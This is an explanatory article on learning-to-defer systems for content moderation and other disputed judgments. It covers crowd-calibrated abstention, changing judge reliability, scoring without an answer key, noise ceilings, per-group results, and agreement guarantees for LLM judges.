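One of their distance measures is half the sum of the differences between the machine's share and the crowd's share for each label. On its own, it has an odd result. If the machine's shares are 60–40 and the crowd's are 63–37, the distance is tiny, so the machine answers even though people disagree. Khurana and colleagues therefore also tried adding the entropy of the machine's shares, which is highest when they are even. The table shows both scores for three invented posts:

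| Machine's shares | Crowd's estimated shares | Distance | Distance plus entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95–5 | 97–3 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| 95–5 | 63–37 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 60–40 | 63–37 | 0.03 | 0.70 |

With a threshold of 0.2 on distance alone, the machine abstains only when it is far more confident than the crowd. With a threshold of 0.4 on the combined score, it abstains on both disputed posts. Whether that is better depends on what the team wants to predict. If the target is the next person's verdict, the machine should answer when it correctly predicts a 63–37 split.

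The researchers compared the system with the usual method, which abstains when the base model's highest share is below a threshold. A stricter threshold makes the machine answer fewer cases but get more of them right. The table gives accuracy averaged over all possible thresholds, from answering everything to answering almost nothing, for the best version of Crowd-Calibrator on each dataset:

| Dataset | Confidence threshold | Crowd-Calibrator |
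|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, same sources as the training data | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Hate speech, tweets from Davidson and colleagues | 69.8% | 72.0% |
| Hate speech, Founta | 77.0% | 79.1% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 57.0% | 72.6% |
| Language inference, ChaosNLI | 81.1% | 85.8% |
| Language inference, WANLI | 72.6% | 73.5% |
| Language inference, ANLI | 28.1% | 33.5% |

On familiar hate speech, the more complex Crowd-Calibrator barely improved on the confidence threshold. The machine could answer 69.8% of texts with Crowd-Calibrator and 69.3% with the threshold while being right 90% of the time. The gains on unfamiliar hate speech are larger, but they are probably overstated because the researchers report whichever group of imitated annotators worked best on each dataset.

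The strongest result is on ChaosNLI, where 100 people had labelled each pair. At 90% accuracy, the machine could answer about 36% of cases, compared with 8% under the confidence threshold. But the test set had only 312 cases, and few teams can collect 100 labels per case. In all these tests, "accuracy" means agreement with the dataset's label, which is usually a majority vote, so a system can raise its accuracy by avoiding disputed cases.

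Crowd-Calibrator determines when the machine should abstain but not who should decide instead. Khurana and colleagues point out that methods like theirs assume a fallback that is more accurate than the machine on the refused cases. That may be true of the slang post, but when judges split 63–37 on a post and nobody has extra information, no single judge is a better fallback.

A deferral system could get more from the same two estimates by keeping distance and entropy separate. A large distance between machine and crowd suggests that the machine can't predict what people will say, while high entropy, meaning an evenly split crowd estimate, suggests that people disagree. Adding the two measures hides this difference. When the distance is large, the system could send the case to one judge if the crowd estimate is near-unanimous, or to a panel if it is divided. If the target is the majority's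 verdict, a team that trusts its crowd estimate completely wouldn't need a judge in either case, because it could give the crowd's leading answer.

### A judge whose reliability changes

Once the system has decided to hand over a case, it has to assess whether a particular judge is a good choice at that moment. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Standard learning to defer would hand these radiologists the same cases at both times.

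Mou and colleagues add time to the deferral rule. At time t,

defer when Pₜ(m = y | x) ≥ the largest P(y | x).

For example, a moderator might be right about 92% of posts of a certain kind at the start of her shift and 80% at the end. If the machine has an 85% chance of being right about such a post, it should hand the post to her early in the shift but decide the case itself late in the shift. Tracking her reliability helps only because it falls from above the machine's to below it. If it fell from 98% to 90%, she should get the post at either time.

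The simpler of their two versions learns a separate deferral score for each position in a sequence, such as the tenth case of a shift. The other uses a recurrent neural network, which processes cases in order and carries a running summary from one to the next. For each case, it combines this summary with the case's features and the most recent result on whether the judge was right. The system gets a result only for cases it hands over, so after keeping a case it reuses the previous result.

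They tested both versions on three tasks:

| Task and measure | Ignores time | Score for each position | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs, three judges (accuracy) | 90.4%, 91.5%, 93.9% | 93.8%, 93.5%, 94.9% | 93.7%, 93.7%, 94.8% |
| Chest X-rays, general and emergency work (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.792, 0.774 | 0.837, 0.807 | 0.836, 0.806 |
| Hate speech, three judges (accuracy) | 90.7%, 91.1%, 93.0% | 91.6%, 92.4%, 93.4% | 92.1%, 92.5%, 93.9% |

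All the judges were simulated, some more realistically than others. For the photographs, the researchers copied the changing accuracy of three real online workers, one of whom was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then deteriorated sharply. When the researchers replayed the workers' actual answers, the recurrent network still gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, although the smallest gain could be due to chance. This is the best evidence that the method works on real people, but the researchers chose these workers because their reliability changed so much. Of 2,571 workers, only 18 became more than 10 percentage points less accurate between the first and second halves of their session.

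The X-ray test is less informative about real radiologists. The researchers took its pattern of declining accuracy from a study of how closely trainees' reports matched the final versions over a working week. After they rescaled the decline to radiologists' measured accuracy, it was too small to change which cases the system should hand over, so they exaggerated it. They describe the result as a stress test.

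The hate speech experiment used three invented patterns of moderator performance over sequences of ten tweets: steady decline, a warm-up followed by fatigue, and improvement with practice. As in Mozannar and Sontag's hate speech test, the simulated moderator's mistakes did not depend on how disputed a tweet was.

This method assumes that the correct label stays fixed while the judge changes, because only the judge's probability depends on t in the formula, and P(y | x) doesn't. A fixed label makes sense for a photograph of a cat, but the standard for an offensive post can change. Suppose a harmless word becomes an insult, and one moderator notices before her colleagues and starts removing posts that contain it. If the labels come from last year's majority, the system will record a fall in her accuracy and give her fewer of these posts.

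Training also requires a label for every case, so that the system can learn when the judge tends to be right. Once trained, the system relies little on feedback. On the photographs, withholding feedback lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points, because the network had already learned each worker's usual pattern. Feedback mattered more when a simulated worker had an unexpected lapse, but it added at most about 0.6 points in the reported test. A team could therefore do without daily feedback if a moderator's pattern is regular, but it would still need some measure of her reliability for the system to learn that pattern.

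### What could replace the feedback

On a value question, a team could measure a judge's reliability by how often she agrees with her own past answers. The system would occasionally show her a post she has judged several times before and count a match with her usual answer as correct. This measure rewards consistency, whatever the answer, so a moderator who leaves every post up would score 100%, and the system would send fewer cases to one who has changed her mind for good reasons.

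The measure is more useful on easy posts, where a changed answer is more likely to be a slip. Participants in the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues were over 99% stable on easy pairs. If a moderator is 99% consistent on easy posts, she has an 18% chance of slipping at least once in 20 of them. If fatigue lowers her consistency to 90%, the chance rises to 88%. A slip is therefore a reasonable warning sign, though checking for one takes 20 extra judgments. But a tired moderator might still handle the easy posts correctly while rushing the hard ones.

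The team could instead measure how often she agrees with another moderator who judges the same post. This rewards giving the common answer. On posts that split moderators 63.2 to 36.8, a moderator who always sides with the majority will match a random colleague 63.2% of the time, while one who always dissents will match 36.8% of the time, regardless of how alert they are. A system that chose judges by this score would send disputed posts to people who hold the majority view. That is appropriate if the target is the majority's verdict, but if the target is fair treatment of groups, it gradually excludes the people whose views the system was supposed to include.

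Agreement with peers also falls when the posts become more contested. Suppose most morning posts split moderators 95 to 5 and most evening posts split them 63.2 to 36.8. The average match rate will drop from 90.5% to 53.5% over the day even if no moderator gets tired. A system that treats the drop as a sign of fatigue will decide the evening posts itself instead of handing them to moderators.

One remedy is to compare each moderator's match rate with the rate expected for the posts she received, but this relies on predicted splits that may be wrong by 20 points or more. A better check is to give the same posts to moderators at different points in their shifts. If moderators near the end of a shift match another, rested moderator less often than those near the start, differences between posts can't explain the gap. The team should assign shifts at random where it can, since people who choose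 to work late may have different views.

Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use records of a judge's correctness to monitor individual workers. The danger is greater on value questions, because a record of agreement with peers also shows who holds unpopular opinions. Mou and colleagues recommend using such records only for deferral decisions.

### Unfamiliar judges and changing teams

A deferral system also has to work with judges who weren't in its training data. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024) presents a method that trains on many judges and adapts to a new one from a small set of her past decisions. The method worked on traffic signs and skin lesions, and was especially effective when the judges differed a lot from one another. It assumes that the way each judge decides won't change after training.

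As in Ramgolam and colleagues' method, the new judge's past decisions are useful only alongside the correct answers. If majority labels replaced the correct answers, the system would stop sending her the cases on which she tends to disagree with the majority.

A team could leave out the correct label and have the system predict what the new judge would answer. This would help a team that wants a panel with a certain range of views, though it wouldn't identify the better judge. But a few examples may not be enough. If the new judge gives her usual answer on contested posts 86% of the time, about three of her answers to 20 such posts will differ from her usual view, and the system can't identify which ones.

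Teams also change from day to day. The online method of Dang and colleagues allows for this, but it gets feedback only on the option it chose, so it sometimes has to try others at random to find out whether they have improved. In one version with a proven guarantee, the probability of a random choice at case t is t^(−1/3), once t is at least 8. That is 10% at the thousandth case and 1% at the millionth.

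Random choices are harder to justify when the decision affects someone. A user whose post goes to an unsuitable moderator is more likely to get a wrong decision, in an experiment that mainly benefits later users. The team could reduce the harm by also sending the post to a suitable moderator and acting only on her answer, though this takes two people's time.

The central assumption of Dang and colleagues' method is that the label for a given case comes from a fixed process, even though cases may arrive in any order and judges may change. Otherwise, they write, "the notion of deferring to experts would be ill-posed", because nobody could assess a judge's reliability. In their main test on real data, three simulated judges helped sort 100,000 news stories into four categories, so every decision had a known answer. A platform might instead use successful appeals as feedback, but that would reward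 decisions that users don't contest. A person insulted by a post may have no way to appeal when a moderator keeps it.

The choice of judge can also depend on what information the system gives her. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses a judge and a source of extra information together, weighing the expected gain in accuracy against the cost of both. A judge who does worse than her colleague without extra information may be the better choice if the right information helps her enough.

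This method also learns from labelled cases. If the labels are majority votes, it will favour whatever information brings judges closest to the majority. That could be the message a post replied to, or the author's history of breaking the rules, which can bias a moderator. A team can limit this risk by deciding in advance which facts are relevant and letting the system choose only among those.

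## Testing the system without an answer key

The usual test of a deferral system counts how often its final decisions match the correct answers. A value question has no answer key, so the team has to compare the decisions with something else, and what it chooses can determine which system looks better.

Suppose that on half of a platform's posts, users split 99 to 1 over whether to remove the post, and on the other half they split 63.2 to 36.8. The machine agrees with the majority 99% of the time on the agreed posts and 70% of the time on the contested ones. The platform is comparing two policies. Policy A lets the machine decide every post. Policy B lets it decide only the agreed posts and sends each contested post to one randomly chosen user, who acts as the judge. Assume the machine's errors don't depend on who the judge is.

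Scoring against the majority's verdict only requires averaging the two halves. To match the next person, the machine must either name the majority's answer to someone who holds it or name the minority's answer to someone who holds that:

agreed posts: 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.980
contested posts: 0.70 × 0.632 + 0.30 × 0.368 = 0.553.

A random judge matches the next person on 53.5% of the contested posts. The third possible target is the answer of the judge who receives the post, or who would have received it if the machine had not kept it. Under policy A, this judge is another random person. Under policy B, her answer to a contested post is also the decision, so the decision always matches the target.

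| Scored against | Agreed posts, both policies | Contested posts, A | Contested posts, B | A overall | B overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's verdict | 99.0% | 70.0% | 63.2% | 84.5% | 81.1% |
| Next person's verdict | 98.0% | 55.3% | 53.5% | 76.7% | 75.8% |
| Judge who is or would be asked | 98.0% | 55.3% | 100% | 76.7% | 99.0% |

Policy A scores higher than policy B in the first two comparisons and more than 22 points lower in the third, although neither policy has changed. A platform that prefers policy B could truthfully advertise 99% agreement with human judges, but half of that figure comes from comparing people's answers with those same answers.

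### The noise ceiling

Policy A's 76.7% is better than it looks, because even a perfect machine would score only 81.1%, the noise ceiling for these posts. Such a machine would always give the majority's answer, which would match the next person's on 99% of the agreed posts and 63.2% of the contested ones. A coin toss would score 50%, so policy A covers about 86% of the distance between guessing and the ceiling.

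How accurately a machine can predict one person's answers is limited by how consistently she answers the same question. In the larger kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, even a machine that knew every participant's usual choice would match their next answers only 80% to 94% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. A team that sees 80% on one pair and 94% on another might wrongly conclude that its machine has learned people's preferences less well for the first pair.

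The ceiling also changes what it means to match human performance. A randomly chosen judge would match the next person on 75.8% of all these posts, so policy A scores slightly higher than a human would. It does so because it gives the popular answer more often than a random person does, which is not evidence of better judgment. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) makes a related point about medicine, where an expert may score no better than someone labelling at random if the reference answers vary widely.

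Estimating a ceiling takes repeated answers. If a judge's two answers to the same kind of case match with probability M, and her stability is the same on every such case, then

stability = (1 + √(2M − 1)) / 2.

If the judge's repeated answers match 82% of the time, the formula gives a ceiling of 90%, assuming she is equally consistent on every case. If she instead always repeats her answer on half of the cases and tosses a coin on the rest, her answers match 75% of the time and the formula gives about 85%, but the true ceiling is 75%. The team should therefore estimate the ceiling separately for easy and contested cases.

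A score above the ceiling needs an explanation. The machine may have seen the test answers during training, or it may have information that predicts the judge's variation, such as the hour of the day. Policy B scored 99%, far above the ceiling of 81.1%, because the test included no fresh answers to the contested posts.

### Held-out judges

To get a fresh answer, the team can have several people judge each test case separately and set one person's answer aside. It then scores the machine and each of the other people against that answer, and repeats this with each person's answer in turn. This is the testing version of leaving out a judge's own label in training, and it would reduce policy B's score from 99.0% to 75.8%.

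*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) uses this design, but few of the available cases were usable. The comparison needs photographs that all three dermatologists reviewed, and the public release has 716 such cases. In 318 of them, all three considered the images good enough to grade. Because of how the release stores the labels, the researchers had to reconstruct three separate sets of diagnoses for each case, and they kept only 78. The dermatologists gave more diagnoses per case and were less confident on those 78 than on the 240 that were dropped. The models' and dermatologists' scores on the 78 may therefore not be a reliable guide to their scores on ordinary cases.

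One held-out answer per case is also a noisy target. Policy A leads policy B by only 0.9 points when both are scored against the next person's verdict, all of it from the contested posts. With one held-out answer per post, the team would need roughly 22,000 posts for an 80% chance of detecting this lead. If enough people had judged each post for the team to know its exact split, the team would need about 1,500.

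Held-out judges cannot reveal a mistake that everyone in the pool makes, such as misreading the same slang. They also can't show how people the team never recruited would answer, and a held-out answer given by mistake counts as much as one the judge would defend.

### Repeated cases

By showing judges some of the test cases again, the team can find its ceilings and how much of a low score comes from judges changing their own answers. The team can also run the whole system again on the same cases, which is less common and just as useful. Policy A gives an identical post the same decision every time if the machine is deterministic, but under policy B, a contested post that goes to a new random judge gets a different decision 46.5% of the time. A user couldn't learn from any of the three scores in the first table that an identical post might get a different decision tomorrow.

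Language models can also be inconsistent judges. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier tested models that developers use to rate other systems' writing and found that their scores varied from one run to the next. The researchers call the scores almost arbitrary in the worst case. A team that uses such a model instead of held-out people to save money would have to measure its consistency first, and even high consistency wouldn't show that the model answers as those people would.

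In *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021), Gordon and colleagues used held-out people and also allowed for each person's inconsistency. They estimated each person's stable opinion by separating it from noise, then scored a classifier against those opinions one person at a time. The toxic-comment score that fell from 0.95 to 0.73 comes from this work. *Discrepancy Ratio*, by Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues, had earlier addressed a similar problem with medical images on which experts often disagree. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* that both methods handle only questions with two possible answers.

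Repetition says nothing about whether a steady answer is a good one, so a moderator with a fixed prejudice will pass perfectly.

### Comparing whole distributions

A machine that predicts how people will split should be tested on the split as well as on its leading answer. Let pᵢ be the share of people who give answer i and qᵢ the share the machine predicts. Total variation, ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|, is the distance between machine and crowd from Crowd-Calibrator. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both sets of shares with their average, mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2:

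½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ).

Both measures run from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when they have no answer in common. They can still rank machines differently. The table scores four predictions for a post on which people split 63.2 to 36.8:

| Machine's prediction | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon | Names the leading answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63.2–36.8 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 49–51 | 0.142 | 0.015 | No |
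| 31.4–68.6 | 0.318 | 0.074 | No |
| 95–5 | 0.318 | 0.122 | Yes |

The last two predictions are equally far from the truth by total variation. The last one is worse by Jensen-Shannon, which heavily penalizes nearly ruling out an answer that many people give. Yet only the last one leads to the decision most people want. Its overconfidence matters if the system uses predicted disagreement to route cases, because the machine would treat the post as settled. If the machine only has to name the majority's answer, the overconfidence does no harm, but Jensen-Shannon still penalizes it.

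Distances can detect differences that accuracy misses. When Khurana and colleagues trained a hate speech model on soft labels, its predicted shares came slightly closer to people's actual answers on both measures, but its F1 score hardly changed. In *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) found that the ranking of medical imaging models changed significantly when the score accounted for how certain each yes-or-no label was. They recommend scores that work directly on distributions, and show that these take little computation.

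The measured split must be reliable. If three people judge each post like the one in the table, even a perfect machine will have an average total variation of 0.22 from their answers, because three answers are usually too few to match a 63 to 37 split closely. With 100 people, it falls to about 0.04. A team can estimate this sampling error by dividing its raters into two halves and measuring the distance between their splits, although each half's split will be somewhat noisier than the full group's.

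A distance also ignores who holds which opinion, and a system that decides at random can score too well on it. Over many repetitions, policy B's random judges remove and keep contested posts in the same proportions as the population would, so its total variation on those posts is zero. Policy A gives one fixed answer to each contested post and averages 0.45. Policy B is nearly perfect by this measure, even though a person whose post it removes might have kept it with a different judge.

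### When the leading answer is uncertain

Even the majority's verdict may be unclear if only a few people labelled each case. Stutz and colleagues measured how much this matters when testing programs that identify skin conditions. Dermatologists had roughly ranked possible diagnoses for each photograph, choosing from 419 conditions. The usual procedure gives a doctor's first choice a weight of 1, the second ½ and the third ⅓, then counts the condition with the highest total as correct.

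Stutz and colleagues instead used a statistical model to generate 1,000 sets of shares for each case, all plausible given what the doctors had written. They then scored each program against each set's top condition. In one case with six doctors, one program's three best guesses included the top condition in 70% of the sets, while another program's included it in all of them. With a second statistical model, the figures were 52% and 99%.

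The top condition was noticeably uncertain in at least a quarter of the cases. A program's accuracy could vary by up to 4% between the most and least favourable sets, enough to hide a real difference between programs. The ranking of the four programs also changed when they had to identify the three most plausible conditions instead of only the first. For comparison, the researchers applied the method to everyday photographs with about fifty answers each, and only 178 of the test images fell below 99% certainty.

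Two dermatologists then discussed the least certain cases with the researchers. They attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a few cases to mistakes. This was an informal exercise with two people, but it suggests that asking more doctors to look at the same photographs would not have produced a firm answer key.

The researchers choose a number to represent how much they trust the doctors, and the results depend on that choice. They see no way to determine the right value, so they report results for a range of values. A team testing a deferral system could do the same to see whether its preferred policy performs best only under a generous assumption about how reliable the labels are.

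On a value question, readers can easily mistake this kind of certainty for agreement. If 63 out of 100 people want a post removed, and every split in the population was equally likely beforehand, the chance that most of the population wants it removed is over 99%, but 37 of the 100 still oppose removing it. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that certainty usually approaches 100% as the number of annotators grows, even if the case remains ambiguous.

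### Results by group

Every score so far is an average over people, so it can rise while the system gets worse for some of them. Suppose the users in the two-policy comparison belong to two groups. On contested posts, 80% of the larger group, which makes up 70% of users, hold the leading answer, but only 24% of the smaller group do. Together they produce the 63.2 to 36.8 split. The table shows how often the decision matches a random member of each group:

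| Who decides the contested posts | All users | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, policy A | 55.3% | 62.0% | 39.6% |
| Random judge, policy B | 53.5% | 57.9% | 43.1% |
| Machine that always names the leading answer | 63.2% | 80.0% | 24.0% |

Policy A's small advantage comes entirely from the larger group. If the platform improves its machine until it always identifies the majority's answer, the overall score rises by eight points, but the smaller group's score falls by almost sixteen. Whether this tradeoff is acceptable depends on the platform's target, and it is visible only in the last two columns.

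A team needs to know which groups the judges belong to as well as which group each case concerns. The public skin photographs come with the patient's age group, sex, skin type and self-reported race or ethnicity, so researchers can check whether a program does worse for some groups of patients. For a post that insults a minority, the team would also want to know how members of that minority judged it.

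Measuring results by group takes a lot of data. If 200 members of the smaller group each judged one contested post, the difference between the two policies for that group would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, much larger than the 3.5 points in the table. The method can also only find divisions between groups that are recorded in the data. If the disagreement is between parents and everyone else, a breakdown by age and gender may show very little.

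### Reporting under several targets

Reporting several scores is useful because no single score would have fully described the two policies. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that two scores are guaranteed to rank every pair of systems in the same order only if one always rises with the other. If the scores ever move in opposite directions, they will disagree about which system is better for some pair of systems and some pattern of human answers. Matching the majority and matching the distribution of answers are two scores that can disagree in this way.

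Guerdan and colleagues studied language models that judge text in place of people ("LLM judges"). Their main concern is that an answer form may force people to choose between answers they consider equally reasonable. Suppose 40% of people would call a comment toxic, 30% would call it not toxic, and 30% would accept either answer. If nine out of ten in the last group choose "not toxic" when they have to pick, only 43% of people will answer "toxic", though 70% consider that answer reasonable. A platform that hides comments when at least half its users would accept the label "toxic" should hide this one, but would keep it if it relied on the forced answers.

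When people must choose one answer, a 43 to 57 split looks the same whether or not some of them were undecided. An automated rater that defaults to "toxic" when uncertain will also appear to disagree with people whose opinions it reproduces. The remedy is to let people mark every answer they find reasonable, or to add an option such as "maybe" and tell them to use it when both answers are acceptable.

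The researchers tested five commercial models on public comments that people had rated for toxicity. One option in the original form was "not toxic or hard to say", so nobody knows how many of the people who chose it would also have accepted "toxic". The table shows how often two of the models made the same decision as the 50% rule under different assumptions about that share:

| Share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
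|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

Scoring against the most common forced answer favoured Sonnet in every row, even the last two, where Mistral Small did far better. Mistral Small's results are consistent with calling nearly every comment toxic, so its 100% is weak evidence that it is a good model. Which model is better depends on information the original form did not collect.

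The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. When people had to pick a single answer, the researchers ended up choosing automated raters that performed up to 31% worse than those they chose when people could mark several. These figures concern the choice of an automated rater, but a team that uses forced answers to choose between deferral policies runs the same risk.

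In the earlier version's simulations, the decision to allow or suppress an item differed from the population's 30% of the time when it was based on one rating. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of rater more than any other change the researchers tried. Careless errors by people had less effect on which rater was judged better, because they affected only the human side of each comparison, but they distorted estimates of the amount of toxic content.

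For programs that analyse surgery, *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) similarly recommends reporting how much human annotators vary, choosing a score that fits the known ambiguities, and checking how much uncertainty in the labels changes the results. A team could report how well its deferral system matches the majority, a held-out person and each group, with the relevant ceiling beside each figure. The team should also name its main target before seeing any results, because it is easy to pick a flattering score afterwards when there are several.

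When several scores all come from the same group of people, anything the group overlooks will be missing from every score. Comparing the scores can show that the choice of target affects the result, but not which target the platform should use.

### What a guarantee of agreement covers

Some methods guarantee a minimum level of agreement with people instead of only measuring it. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents one for automated raters that compare two pieces of text. The user chooses a target, such as 90% agreement, and an acceptable chance of missing it, such as 10%. The method then uses a few hundred cases that people have already labelled to set a confidence threshold, and the system answers only when its confidence is above that threshold.

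The method starts with a very strict threshold and relaxes it step by step. At each step, it counts how often the model disagrees with the human labels on the cases it would answer, then calculates the highest true disagreement rate that is plausible given that count. It stops before that rate exceeds the limit. For example, if the limit is 10% and the model would answer 200 of the labelled cases, it can disagree with the human labels on at most 14 of them, or 7%. With 15 disagreements, a true rate above 10% would be too plausible.

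To estimate confidence, Jung and colleagues prompt the model several times with examples of different people's preferences and check whether its answers agree. If a cheap model isn't confident enough, the case moves to a more expensive one, and if no model is confident enough, the system gives no answer. On summaries of online posts, with a target of 90%, the system answered 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 trials. GPT-4 used alone, with its own confidence as the threshold, met the target in 42% of trials. On conversations with chatbots, with a target of 85%, the system answered 63.2% of cases and met the target in 91.0% of trials.

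The guarantee of agreement with "humans" meant something different in each test. Each summary had labels from several people, and the system had to match the majority. Each chatbot conversation had one person's label, so the system had to match that person. On contested cases, 85% agreement with one person is harder to guarantee than 85% agreement with the majority, because the noise ceiling is lower.

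In either form, the guarantee holds on average across the people who supplied the labels. If one annotator in ten always disagrees with the rest, a system that always matches the rest still achieves 90% agreement while never matching that minority. The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested the guarantee on text from chatbots absent from the labelled cases, and it held in more than 90% of trials. They did not test it on a new population of people, or on the same people after they had changed their minds.

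The guarantee covers only the cases that the system answers. When the researchers collected three to five further opinions on each chatbot conversation, an average of 90.2% of people supported the majority's choice on cases the system answered, compared with 81.5% on cases it declined. This is good evidence that the system leaves the more contested cases to people, as its designers intended, but it also means that the guarantee does not cover those cases.

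On the platform's posts, a guarantee of 90% agreement with the next person would rule out policy A, which reaches only 76.7%. The machine could meet the target by handing over at least three quarters of the contested posts, and policy B hands over all of them. But the machine matches the next person on 55.3% of those posts and a random judge on only 53.5%, so handing them over slightly lowers the whole system's match rate.
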